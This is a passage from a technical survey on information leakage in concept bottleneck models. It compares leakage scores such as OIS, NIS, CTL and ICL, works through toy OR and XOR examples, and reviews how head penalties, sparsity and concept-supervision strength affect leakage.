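|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Majority vote, CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Per image, CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Per image, CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than the probe on its concept probabilities. The probe on its vectors closed that gap, so the missing information was in the vectors, which a user does not see. The CBM also has a gap, of up to 3.6 points, although its head receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this smaller gap may come from how the head and the probe were trained. If so, gaps of a few points are weak evidence of leakage.

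The difference in accuracy between soft and thresholded probabilities fits the idea that leakage is whatever soft concepts add to hard ones. With majority-vote labels, this difference is below one point for both models, but both still leak. Their thresholded concepts alone identify the species in about 69% of images, far more than the per-image annotations support. Training on these labels led the encoder to output something close to a code for the species, which thresholding preserves because it consists of zeros and ones.

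The same limit applies to the tree-based inspection that Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, because it uses the hard model as a baseline and assumes that model is free of leakage. They compare the decision paths of a tree that uses hard concepts with those of a tree that uses soft ones. Where the soft tree adds splits to a path, it is using the exact value of a prediction, not just which side of the threshold it falls on. This locates leakage in particular groups of examples, which a single score for the whole model cannot do.

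### The impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed two scores that measure how well concept predictions reveal other concepts. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), they train a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned concept $i$, and record its AUC. Doing this for every pair of the $k$ concepts gives a table of AUC values, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. They then build the same table from the true concepts, $\pi(c, c)$, to show how much the concepts reveal about one another anyway. The score is the overall distance between the two tables:

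$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\pi(\hat{c}, c)_{ij} - \pi(c, c)_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

The factor $2/k$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, where 0 means the tables match. OIS uses a trained network instead of estimating mutual information directly, so it also works for concepts that the model represents as vectors.

The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures information about a true concept that is spread over several learned concepts. For each true concept, the learned concepts whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold form a "niche". A small network then predicts the true concept from the learned concepts outside the niche. NIS is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all true concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the learned concepts outside the niche reveal nothing about the true concept.

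To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed concept predictions by hand for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each prediction was a random number below 0.05 for an absent concept and above 0.95 for a present one. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Each prediction therefore revealed all five concepts, while concept accuracy stayed perfect. From the pure to the impure version, OIS rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and NIS from 0.66 to 0.72. An older score that relies on estimated mutual information was 99.9% for both. The researchers suspect that its estimate was too coarse, which is plausible since the intervals were only about 0.003 wide.

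They also trained one dSprites model on ordinary images and another on images whose background colour indicated the class 75% of the time. On images without the colour cue, both models predicted the concepts well, but the second was much worse at predicting the label. Its OIS and NIS were higher, which suggests that its concept predictions had encoded the background.

The scores do not separate leakage from inaccuracy, which matters for regularisation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe OIS as measuring undesired information that is "encoded, or lacking, in the learnt concepts". Because the formula squares differences, both excess and missing information raise the score. An inaccurate concept prediction has a low AUC for its own concept, and this raises OIS even if the prediction contains no information it should not.

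Inaccuracy can also raise NIS. A prediction whose correlation with its own concept is 0.7 falls outside its own niche at every threshold above 0.7, and NIS then counts its legitimate information as impurity. NIS also has no baseline from the true concepts. The pure version scored 0.66 instead of 0.5 largely because the concepts were already correlated.

Even a hard model with no leakage would have an OIS above zero, because its mistakes add to the score. Its NIS would be about 0.5 or higher, since an AUC rarely falls below chance.

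OIS and NIS can also be too low. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* examines whether a concept prediction depends only on the part of the input where that concept appears. Across models of different depths on a dataset with two objects, some predictions depended heavily on the wrong region, but neither score indicated impurity in any of the models. The scores compare predictions with true concepts on ordinary data, so they cannot detect a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. Detecting one requires changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

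### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues turn their two inequalities into scores by subtracting the baseline and rescaling. Let $\Delta_i = I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$ be the excess information that a learned concept carries about the label, and let $\Delta_{ij} = I(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j) - I(c_i; c_j)$ be the excess that two learned concepts carry about each other. In the version that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) are

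$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(\Delta_i, 0)}{H(y)}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max(\Delta_{ij}, 0)}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)\,H(\hat{c}_j)}}.$$

The score for a whole model is the average over concepts or over pairs.

The OR task shows how far these scores and OIS can disagree. The table assumes that estimates are perfect and that the second learned concept equals its true value. Its first rows repeat the three versions of the first learned concept from the earlier table, and the last row replaces that concept with a coin toss unrelated to the input.

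| First learned concept | CTL of that concept | ICL of the pair | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| A copy of the label | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| An unrelated coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The coin toss contains no information, so it cannot leak. CTL and ICL are correctly zero for it, but OIS is higher than for either of the leaking versions. However, CTL and ICL do not show that the coin toss is useless as a concept prediction, so they are only meaningful alongside concept accuracy.

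CTL also measures a net difference, so gains and losses of information can cancel out. Suppose the encoder swaps the two concepts, so that each prediction matches the other concept. In the OR task, both concepts are equally informative about the label, so CTL is zero. ICL is also zero because the two predictions are still independent of each other. Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, but a smaller exchange is harder to notice, because a prediction can lose some information about its own concept and gain as much from elsewhere, leaving the total unchanged.

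Clipping sets negative scores to zero, which hides cases where a prediction is less informative than the true concept. It also turns random estimation errors into a slight upward bias, because it removes negative errors but keeps positive ones.

A more serious problem is that CTL is calculated from one concept at a time and ICL from one pair. Let the label be a fair coin toss $h$ that no concept records, and let $r$ be an irrelevant image feature, such as whether the background is bright. The encoder slightly adjusts the first prediction if $r = 1$, and the second if $r$ and $h$ differ. Neither prediction alone contains information about $h$, and the two are independent, so CTL and ICL are both zero. OIS is also zero, because $h$ is not one of the concepts. But a flexible head can recover the label perfectly by comparing the two adjustments. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues gives one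 full bit of leakage, because it uses both predictions together.

Ordinary training may never produce such a code. A milder version can arise without any coordination between concepts. With 112 concepts, each prediction can contain a little information about the species, and the average leakage per concept stays small even if the predictions together identify the bird.

Another difference is that ICL compares two learned concepts, whereas OIS compares a learned concept with the true value of another, as Espinosa Zarlenga does in his later definition of interconcept leakage. If the biopsy model encoded signs of metastasis in two of its concepts, ICL could detect what they share, but OIS could not unless metastasis was related to one of the true concepts. Both measures have to compare two different concepts, because no prediction can contain more information about its own concept than the true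 value does, which is $I(c_i; c_i) = H(c_i)$.

The scores are also harder to apply to vectors, because the mutual information of a vector is not comparable with that of a single number. The scores can be applied to a CEM's concept probabilities instead, but this leaves out most of what the head receives. In the bird CEM with per-image labels, it would leave out the source of 16 points of accuracy.

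### Testing the scores against interventions

A leakage score is useful in practice if it predicts which models will fail when someone corrects their concepts. Accuracy cannot do this, since it would not have helped a developer choose between the two 3dshapes models. OIS and NIS did better in the dSprites comparison, where both were considerably higher for the logit model, which failed under intervention, than for the probability model.

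Results from a few models on one artificial dataset are weak evidence, and OIS may be less reliable when models also differ in concept accuracy, because it counts mistakes as impurity. Lost accuracy is an imperfect sign of leakage, so a score that tracks it closely may not measure leakage accurately. A score that predicts failed interventions may still be enough for someone who wants to correct a model's concepts.

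### Measuring how the head uses concepts

CTL, ICL, OIS and NIS measure the concept predictions, not the head. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead define leakage by how the model decides: a model leaks when relevant information does not support its decisions. Their Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC) is meant to quantify this, and they used it to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes. They report that on common image datasets a model can match the best accuracy while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

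Schoen and colleagues present ICC as the first metric to quantify leakage directly. Whether it is the first depends on what "directly" means, since OIS and NIS are two years older. ICC is also narrower than its purpose suggests, because it measures which concepts contribute to a prediction. Wing colour is relevant to identifying a crow, so a head that uses it looks reasonable. If the number for wing colour also encodes beak shape, ICC will not reveal it.

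### Why a regulariser can pass one test and fail another

If a training rule changes the first concept in the OR task from a coin toss to the accurate but leaking version, OIS falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so the concepts appear purer, but CTL rises from 0 to 0.62, so they appear to leak severely. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. A regulariser that improves concept accuracy will tend to lower OIS even if the extra information remains, and one that reduces concept accuracy will tend to raise it. This affects how to interpret the results for the information-bottleneck penalties in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which rely on OIS and NIS.

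In sequential training, the encoder is trained before the head, so a penalty on the head cannot alter CTL, ICL, OIS or NIS, even if it completely changes how the head uses the leaked information. Only interventions or a measure such as ICC could detect that change. In joint training, the penalty can also change the encoder, and the scores then change too.

Some regularisers penalise a leakage score directly, as one does for concepts-task leakage (CTL) in multimodal models. A lower CTL is then expected, but the information may have spread over several concepts in amounts too small for CTL to detect. A measure computed over all the concepts together is a better check. Low scores can also mean that the information never passes through the concepts, as with the energy-based CBM in *Measuring What Matters*.

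Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons too, because a regulariser that makes a model worse at everything will often reduce its leakage. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) guards against this by comparing only models with similar predictive performance. It studies a penalty that encourages a set of models to differ in their concept predictions, which they could do by encoding extra information. On a dataset of animal photographs, neither CTL nor ICL rose with the penalty. That is reasonable evidence against leakage in single concepts and pairs, but both scores could have missed information spread across larger groups of concepts.

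## Penalties and simplicity constraints on the head

Designers restrict the head of a CBM mainly to make it easier to read. A single linear layer gives each concept one weight per label, and a penalty on the weights keeps them small or sets most of them to zero. An encoder trained jointly with the head can compensate for these restrictions by changing its concept predictions, which is impossible if the encoder's training ended before the head's began. Whether the encoder can adapt in this way explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether simple heads reduce leakage.

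### A linear head on an XOR task

Let the label $y = c_1$ XOR $c_2$ be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and let all four combinations be equally likely. A linear head computes $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2$ and predicts 1 if the result exceeds a threshold. The two cases with label 1 have scores of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the two with label 0 have scores of 0 and $w_1 + w_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the scores for label 1 cannot both lie above the threshold while the scores for label 0 both lie below it. A linear head given the true concepts therefore gets at most three of the four cases right.

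A jointly trained encoder can avoid this limit by shifting its soft concept predictions slightly according to the label. Suppose it outputs 0.0 for an absent concept when the label is 0, and 0.4 when the label is 1. For a present concept, it outputs 0.6 when the label is 0, and 1.0 when the label is 1. The head adds the predictions for the two concepts and predicts label 1 if the sum exceeds 1.3.

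| True concepts $(c_1, c_2)$ | Label | Learned concepts | Sum | Predicted label | Sum after full intervention | Predicted label after full intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4, 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The model predicts every label correctly, and every concept prediction is on the correct side of 0.5. But replacing both predictions with the true values lowers label accuracy to 25%, which is worse than guessing. Each learned concept completely determines the XOR label, even though a single true concept gives no information about it. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is therefore 1 for both concepts, the highest possible value. Each learned concept also reveals the other one, so the interconcept score (ICL) is 1 as well.

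This works only if the shifts are large. If the encoder raises 0 and lowers 1 by the same amount, that amount must exceed one third, however large the head's weights are. Strong concept supervision can prevent such large shifts, in which case the model can reach only 75% accuracy. Giving the head the product $c_1c_2$ as an extra input would allow full accuracy without leakage, because $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$ equals the label exactly.

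The example is constructed, so it does not show that training would find this solution. It suggests a possible explanation for an x-ray result that surprised Koh and colleagues: their models benefited less from corrected concepts after a linear head replaced a three-layer one. A head that has adapted to shifted predictions can make errors when a correction removes the shift. Koh and colleagues did not measure leakage in that comparison, so this explanation is a guess.

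### How weight penalties reward a stronger label signal

Penalising large weights can also restrict a head. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of $\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss. L1 regularisation, also known as the lasso, adds a multiple of $\sum_i |w_i|$ and tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

Take two images with different labels, and let $s_i$ be the difference between their predictions for concept $i$. A linear head's scores for the two images then differ by $\sum_i w_i s_i$. If this difference has to reach a margin $m$ for the head to separate the images confidently, the smallest penalties that allow it are

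$$\min \sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{m^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}, \qquad \min \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{m}{\max_i |s_i|}.$$

The table gives the minimum L1 and L2 penalties for a margin of 1. The L2 minimum follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and occurs when each weight is proportional to $s_i$. The L1 minimum occurs when all the weight is on the concept with the largest difference.

| Differences between the two images | Smallest L2 penalty | Smallest L1 penalty |
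|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in one concept | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 in each of ten concepts | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 in one concept | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 in one concept and 0.1 in nine others | 2.9 | 2 |

Under L2, increasing the label signal in any concept lowers the penalty, so joint training favours encoders that spread the signal over many concepts. CTL can miss information spread in this way. Under L1, only the strongest signal affects the penalty, which favours concentrating label information in a single concept. Both penalties treat the part of $s_i$ that comes from the concept's true value the same as the part that is leakage.

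The incentive to leak exists even when the head is adequate. In the OR task, a linear head on the true concepts needs a weight of at least $m$ on each concept, which gives an L2 penalty of $2m^2$. If the encoder outputs 0.4 instead of 0 for an absent concept whenever the label is 1, a weight of $m/1.4$ on each is enough, and the penalty falls to $1.02m^2$. The leakage roughly halves the penalty without making any label prediction more accurate.

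However, a stronger penalty does not always increase the pressure to leak. In joint training, the label loss pushes on a concept prediction in proportion to $w(\hat{y} - y)$, the head's weight times the error in the predicted label. Suppose the label is 1 and the head's score is $w/2$. At $w = 10$, the predicted label is already close to 1, so the push has a size of only 0.07. At $w = 2$, the size is 0.54, because the error is larger and the concept still affects the prediction. At $w = 0.2$, it falls to 0.10, because the concept now has little effect on the prediction. A moderate penalty could therefore increase leakage, while a very strong one would suppress both leakage and accuracy.

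When concepts are logits, the encoder can also reduce the penalty by scaling them up. Doubling every logit lets the head halve its weights and adds no information. Soft concepts cannot exceed 1, so an encoder that already outputs values near 0 and 1 has less room to rescale.

Dropout on the concept predictions should act somewhat like an L2 penalty. The head has to predict the label even when some concepts are switched off, so the encoder can lower the loss by repeating label information across several concepts.

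The claims above are derived rather than measured. A direct test would compare leakage across jointly trained models that differ only in the strength of the penalty or dropout. The experiments below instead vary either the form of the head or the sparsity of a head trained on a finished encoder.

### Measured leakage with a misspecified head

Parisini and colleagues tested heads that were misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation between concepts and label. They compared models that had a linear head to models whose head was expressive enough to capture that relation. Leakage was higher with the linear head in seven of the nine model classes.

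This agrees with the XOR example but is not strong evidence by itself. If leakage were equally likely to rise or fall in each class, and the classes were independent, seven or more increases would occur about 9% of the time.

The result for TabularToy, the numerical dataset, also has a problem. Parisini and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.687 for a linear head, but a linear head could reach 100% on the label rule they print, $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \ge 2$. With binary concepts, this rule holds exactly when the third concept is present together with at least one of the other two. Despite its product term, it is therefore equivalent to the linear rule $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 \ge 3$ in all eight cases.

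The experiment may have used a different rule from the printed one, or something other than linearity may have limited the head. For example, a head without an intercept could not express the printed rule. It would need negative weights on the first and third concepts to reject either one alone, but those weights would have to add up to a positive number to accept both together. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, higher leakage on TabularToy is poor evidence about misspecified heads. The other datasets do not depend on this rule.

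### Sparse heads on a finished encoder

Other researchers recommend restricting the head to control leakage. Their models usually take concepts from large pretrained systems, because annotating thousands of concepts by hand is expensive. As in sequential training, the encoder is complete before the head starts training.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, built such a model. A language model lists visual features for each class, and an object detector searches the training images for them. The encoder learns to predict the detected features. A linear head then trains on the frozen encoder's logits with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties. To measure the sparsity of the head, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

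$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $k$ the number of concepts and $W$ the head's weight matrix. They recommend an NEC of about 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect every concept behind a decision.

Their case for sparsity starts from concepts that mean nothing. Suppose a pretrained network, the backbone, describes each image with $d$ numbers, and each "concept" is a random weighted sum of them. Srivastava and colleagues compare a linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original numbers with the best linear head on $k$ random concepts. They prove that the average squared error of this approximation is at most

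$$v_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the variance of the image descriptions in the direction in which they vary most. The error is zero once $k$ reaches $d$. With enough concepts, a linear head can therefore recover everything that a linear classifier could learn from the image descriptions, whatever the concepts are called.

Limiting how many concepts each class can use should make this harder. The table gives label accuracy for random concepts and for VLG-CBM. The average covers six limits from 5 to 30 concepts per class.

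| Dataset and backbone | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), CLIP | 67.55% | 77.45% | 88.55% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), CLIP | 29.52% | 47.21% | 65.73% | 66.48% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), CLIP | 18.04% | 39.63% | 59.74% | 62.70% |
| CUB (birds), CLIP | 25.37% | 40.13% | 60.38% | 66.03% |
| CUB (birds), ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 73.44% | 75.79% | 75.82% |

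CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and ResNet-18 is an ordinary image classifier. With CLIP, the limit sharply reduces accuracy with random concepts but reduces it much less with VLG-CBM. This supports the claim that sparsity makes it harder to exploit information scattered across many concepts.

The ResNet-18 result is an exception. Five random concepts per species gave 68.91% accuracy, well above the 53.51% of LF-CBM, an earlier model that learned named concepts with help from CLIP. The ResNet-18 features may already have separated the species so well that a few random combinations were enough. A low NEC therefore does not guarantee that a model's accuracy comes from what its concepts mean.

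Sparsity more clearly helps with explanations, since it at least lets a reader see which concepts the head uses. People often display only the top five concepts behind a decision, even when the head uses hundreds. To test whether such explanations are faithful, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per species in several bird models. This changed the prediction for 49.21% of images in LF-CBM, which had no limit on NEC, but for only 0.12% in VLG-CBM.

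*Concept Flow Models* (2026) also restricts how the head combines concepts, by dividing the decision into a hierarchy of stages, each with its own small bottleneck. Its theoretical argument again uses random concepts. If a linear classifier can separate the classes from $d$ numbers per image, on the order of $d$ random concepts preserve this separation in an ordinary CBM. A hierarchy with $m$ decision points needs about $m$ times as many, because each point requires its own set. Random concepts are therefore less useful for a given total number of concepts, but a concept that encodes the label directly could still pass through a small bottleneck.

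### Label information that a sparse head cannot remove

In VLG-CBM, label information can be present before the head begins to train. The detector annotates each image by searching only for features that the language model listed for that image's class, so it checks a picture of a crow only for items on the crow list. A concept can then come to mean "this image belongs to a class with this item on its list".

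*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested this by replacing every concept name with meaningless text but kept each list assigned to the same class. VLG-CBM could still classify images correctly from only one or two concepts. An NEC limit does not prevent this, since a sparse head can rely on a concept that identifies the class. CTL would also miss some of this leakage if it used these annotations as the true concepts, because the annotations contain the label information.

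Independent comparisons also show that the result varies by dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by how much better learned concepts predict the label than true concepts do. On one dataset, VLG-CBM was the only model that largely avoided leakage, although it predicted labels poorly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, its leakage score was 92%, compared with 41% for an ordinary CBM.

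### Which concepts a sparse linear head selects

A sparse linear head can also choose the wrong concepts from a fixed set. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that linearity itself favours this kind of leakage. In satellite images, for instance, the evidence for "highway" may barely change as the score for "markings and lanes for traffic" rises, then jump when the score passes a certain level. A linear head cannot fit this jump using that score alone. If the score of an irrelevant concept contains a nonlinear function of the first score, the head can combine the two scores to approximate the jump. The irrelevant concept then gets a non-zero weight even though it adds no information about the label.

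Bénard and colleagues replace the linear head with one that learns a curve for each concept. They first fit gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then use the Hoeffding decomposition to rewrite the trees' output as a sum of separate curves. Under mild conditions, the exact decomposition gives a zero curve to any concept that adds no information about the label once the relevant concepts are known.

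To test this, they computed concept scores with CLIP and added irrelevant concepts made from the original scores plus noise. The table shows what share of each head's selected concepts were these leaking ones, with a limit of five concepts per class. The last column is for explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a common method that also learns a curve per concept but has no comparable guarantee.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Sparse linear head | Hoeffding head | EBM head |
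|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 78% | 0% | 40% |
| xView (overhead images) | 3 | 59% | 0% | 3.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 50% | 0% | 1.2% |
| RESISC (overhead images) | 45 | 42% | 3.5% | 64% |
| CUB | 200 | 72% | 24% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72% | 3.8% | – |

With a limit of ten concepts, the linear head's shares were similar, between 48% and 86%. Tightening the limit thus reduced the number of leaking concepts but did little to lower their share of the selection. On RESISC, the EBM head selected more leaking concepts than the linear head, so fitting a curve for each concept does not solve the problem by itself.

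These tests favour the new method to some extent, because Bénard and colleagues injected the kind of leakage that their theorem covers. They acknowledge that concepts-task leakage can still occur. But they found that linear heads behaved oddly even without injected concepts. On EuroSAT, a higher score for "streetlights and road signs" made a linear head more likely to predict "Sea & Lake", even with a limit of five.

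A more flexible head did not always reduce accuracy either. At five concepts per class, the Hoeffding head reached 60.5% on ImageNet, compared with 41.2% for the linear head. On CUB, which has only about 30 images per species, the linear head was more accurate, at 44.1% to the Hoeffding head's 40.4%.

CLIP's scores were fixed in these experiments, so the linear head did not create the leakage. It selected leaking concepts because they compensated for its limits. In joint training, a head with the same limits could also cause the encoder to produce such concepts, as in the XOR example.

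### Filtering concept scores instead of weights

A filter can limit how many concepts reach the head for each image without restricting the head's weights. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) compares a sparse linear head with a filter that keeps the $k$ highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. The model recognises 200 activities in photographs of people, using up to 1,976 concepts scored by CLIP.

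One photograph of someone frying food shows why they wanted to remove weak scores. The sparse head used 332 concepts to classify it. The strongest, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but the 307 smallest contributions together had about as much influence as the top eight. With only the other 25, the model predicted "cooking" instead of "frying".

Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification instead of CTL. Bias amplification is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activities than from predictions of equal quality with random errors. The sparse head reached 41.51% accuracy with 8.19% bias amplification. The filter did better on both, at 43.35% and 7.84%. The difference was largest with few concepts. Keeping the top 30 scores gave 37.5% accuracy, while a sparse head using an average of 31 concepts reached about 12%.

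The improvement in bias is small, and gender is only one kind of information that concepts can leak. The filter still allows some leakage in principle, because the choice of the top $k$ concepts can itself reveal information about the image.

Tong and colleagues also deleted the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the head, but fairness did not improve. They suspect that the new head used gender information in the remaining concepts. When they kept the old head and set the same concepts to zero only at test time, bias amplification fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. Freezing the encoder therefore does not prevent information from reaching the label through other concepts if the head can be retrained.

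### Penalties that suppress useful features as well

A penalty that reduces a head's use of unwanted information can also reduce its use of information that the label depends on. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study this problem in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but do not cause it. For example, a water background is a shortcut for telling seabirds from landbirds, and a model that relies on it fails when a seabird appears on land.

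The linear head receives known concepts $C$, such as beak shape, and features from a separate pretrained network. Some of these features are unnamed causes of the label, $U$, and others are shortcuts, $S$. The head cannot distinguish $U$ from $S$, so L1 and L2 penalties apply to both, but not to $C$.

An L1 penalty can favour a shortcut. Suppose the target is $C + U$ and the shortcut is $S = C + 2U$ in the training data. The head can predict the target exactly as $C + U$ or as $0.5C + 0.5S$. The penalised weight is 1 on the real cause, $U$, but only 0.5 on $S$, so L1 selects the shortcut. Standardising the features, as Hong and colleagues recommend, helps here. If $C$ and $U$ are independent with a variance of 1, rescaling $S$ to the same variance raises its required weight to 1.12, and L1 then selects the real cause.

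Hong and colleagues conclude that an L2 penalty always reduces the weight on shortcuts but also shrinks the weight on unnamed causes. The shrinkage of real causes is a problem, but the guarantee about shortcuts does not hold for every individual weight. Suppose the target equals an unnamed cause $U$, and a shortcut $S$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $U$, both with a variance of 1. Without a penalty, and with plenty of data, the head gives $U$ a weight of 1 and $S$ a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.5 on the average squared error changes these weights to 0.53 and 0.25, so it reduces the weight on the real cause and adds weight to the shortcut. The proof shows shrinkage along certain combinations of features, which does not imply that each weight shrinks.

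Hong and colleagues also examine penalties that vary with each feature's estimated causal effect, so that features with little effect on the label are penalised more. This works if the estimates for shortcuts are close to zero, but wrong estimates can make the head rely more on the shortcut. In their setup, shortcuts have their own features, which the head can weight separately. Leakage is even harder to penalise because the concept and the hidden information share one number and one weight in a leaking CBM, so a linear head cannot reduce its use of one without reducing its use of the other.

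## Stronger concept supervision, and where the information goes

Raising the concept weight λ increases the penalty for every departure from the annotation, so it regularises the concept predictions themselves, whereas a penalty on the head limits how the model uses them. In ordinary CBMs, raising λ usually lowers leakage. In concept embedding models (CEMs), however, the head receives vectors that the concept loss barely constrains. Stronger supervision in CEMs reduces leakage in the displayed probabilities, while the vectors become more informative about other concepts.

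### What a higher concept weight restricts

The concept loss depends on how far a prediction is from its annotation, not on how much information it carries about the task label. Suppose that when a concept is absent, an encoder outputs 0 if the task label is 0 and a higher value if the task label is 1. With cross-entropy, a value of 0.4 adds 0.51λ to the loss for that image, while 0.02 adds only 0.02λ. If the encoder produces exactly these values every time, the head can recover the label as completely from 0.02 as from 0.4, but it needs a weight 20 times larger to get the same effect.

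Stronger supervision therefore shrinks the label signal before it removes any information. The information disappears only when the signal becomes small compared with the other variation in the predictions. A weight penalty on the head would discourage the large weights needed to use a small signal, so the two regularisers together might reduce leakage more than either alone, but this is a conjecture.

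Makonnen and colleagues varied λ in a preliminary experiment with 10,000 artificial examples, each with 1,000 input features. The true concepts depended on the first 160 features. The label, one of five classes, depended on the concepts and on the other 840 features. The researchers trained joint soft models and estimated how much information the concept predictions added about the label beyond what the true concepts provided. This leakage fell as λ rose, whatever the number of concepts.

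Parisini and colleagues found the same trend with their concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores (CTL and ICL), on datasets with both weakly and strongly correlated concepts. Two of their logit models on dSprites, the dataset of simple shapes, illustrate the practical effect. The model with λ = 5 had a concept accuracy of 99.3% and the one with λ = 0.5 had 99.2%, and both predicted the label with 96.5% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the λ = 5 model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, but the λ = 0.5 model fell 13.9 percentage points short.

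They had picked those two models because their accuracies matched, so the pair is weak evidence by itself. A broader comparison covered 12 to 18 combinations of λ and encoding on each of eight datasets, with five training runs per combination. On every dataset, models with higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy when true concepts replaced predicted ones. The correlations ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for 3dshapes, the dataset of coloured solids. These correlations do not isolate the effect of λ, because the models also differed in whether they used probabilities or logits.

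### Where the benefit stops

As λ increased in these experiments, the leakage scores levelled off above zero. The minimum they reached depended on the dataset and the encoding.

The results on sequential training would lead us to expect a floor above zero, since Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even in encoders that never received the label. Raising λ can outweigh the label loss, but it does not remove this second source of leakage. Errors in estimating mutual information might also contribute to the floor, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since hard models scored close to zero.

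At values of about 10 and above, Parisini and colleagues found two further problems:

- Training sometimes failed. On TabularToy, the numerical dataset, only three of five runs exceeded 90% task accuracy. This happened at λ = 10, at λ = 20 and at λ = 50.
- Leakage sometimes rose again. In soft models on 3dshapes, it climbed well above its minimum.

Parisini and colleagues attribute these problems to too much emphasis on the concepts relative to the task. On TabularToy, a linear head given the true concepts reaches 100% accuracy, so a conflict between the two goals probably did not cause the failures. A model could satisfy both losses, but some training runs did not reach such a solution. The renewed leakage on 3dshapes is harder to explain, since a higher λ should pull the concept predictions closer to their annotations.

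The value of 10 is not a general threshold. If a program averages the concept loss over all concepts, each concept's loss has a weight of λ divided by the number of concepts. For the 112 bird attributes, λ = 10 would give each attribute a weight of about 0.09. Parisini and colleagues suggest using CTL and ICL to find a suitable range of λ for each type of model.

### Why supervision cannot replace a missing concept

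With an incomplete concept set, a higher λ can reduce leakage only by limiting what the model can know about the label. This follows from an inequality that holds for any concept predictions:

$$I(\hat{c}; y) \le I(c; y) + I(\hat{c}; y \mid c).$$

The left side is the information that the predictions jointly contain about the label. The first term on the right is the information in the true concepts, and the second is leakage as Makonnen and colleagues define it. Stronger supervision can reduce leakage, but it cannot increase the first term, because the annotations do not contain the missing information. In the experiment with 840 extra features, the fall in leakage therefore also lowered the upper limit on what the head could learn about the label.

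The gradients show why the pressure to leak persists. In the earlier task with one of three concepts missing, a head that receives no hidden information can do no better than $\hat{y} = 0.5$ when the other two disagree. If the label is 1, the error of 0.5 keeps pushing up the prediction for whichever of the two is absent. In a soft model whose linear head has weight $w$ on each concept, this push outweighs the concept loss near $\hat{c} = 0$ whenever $w > 2\lambda$.

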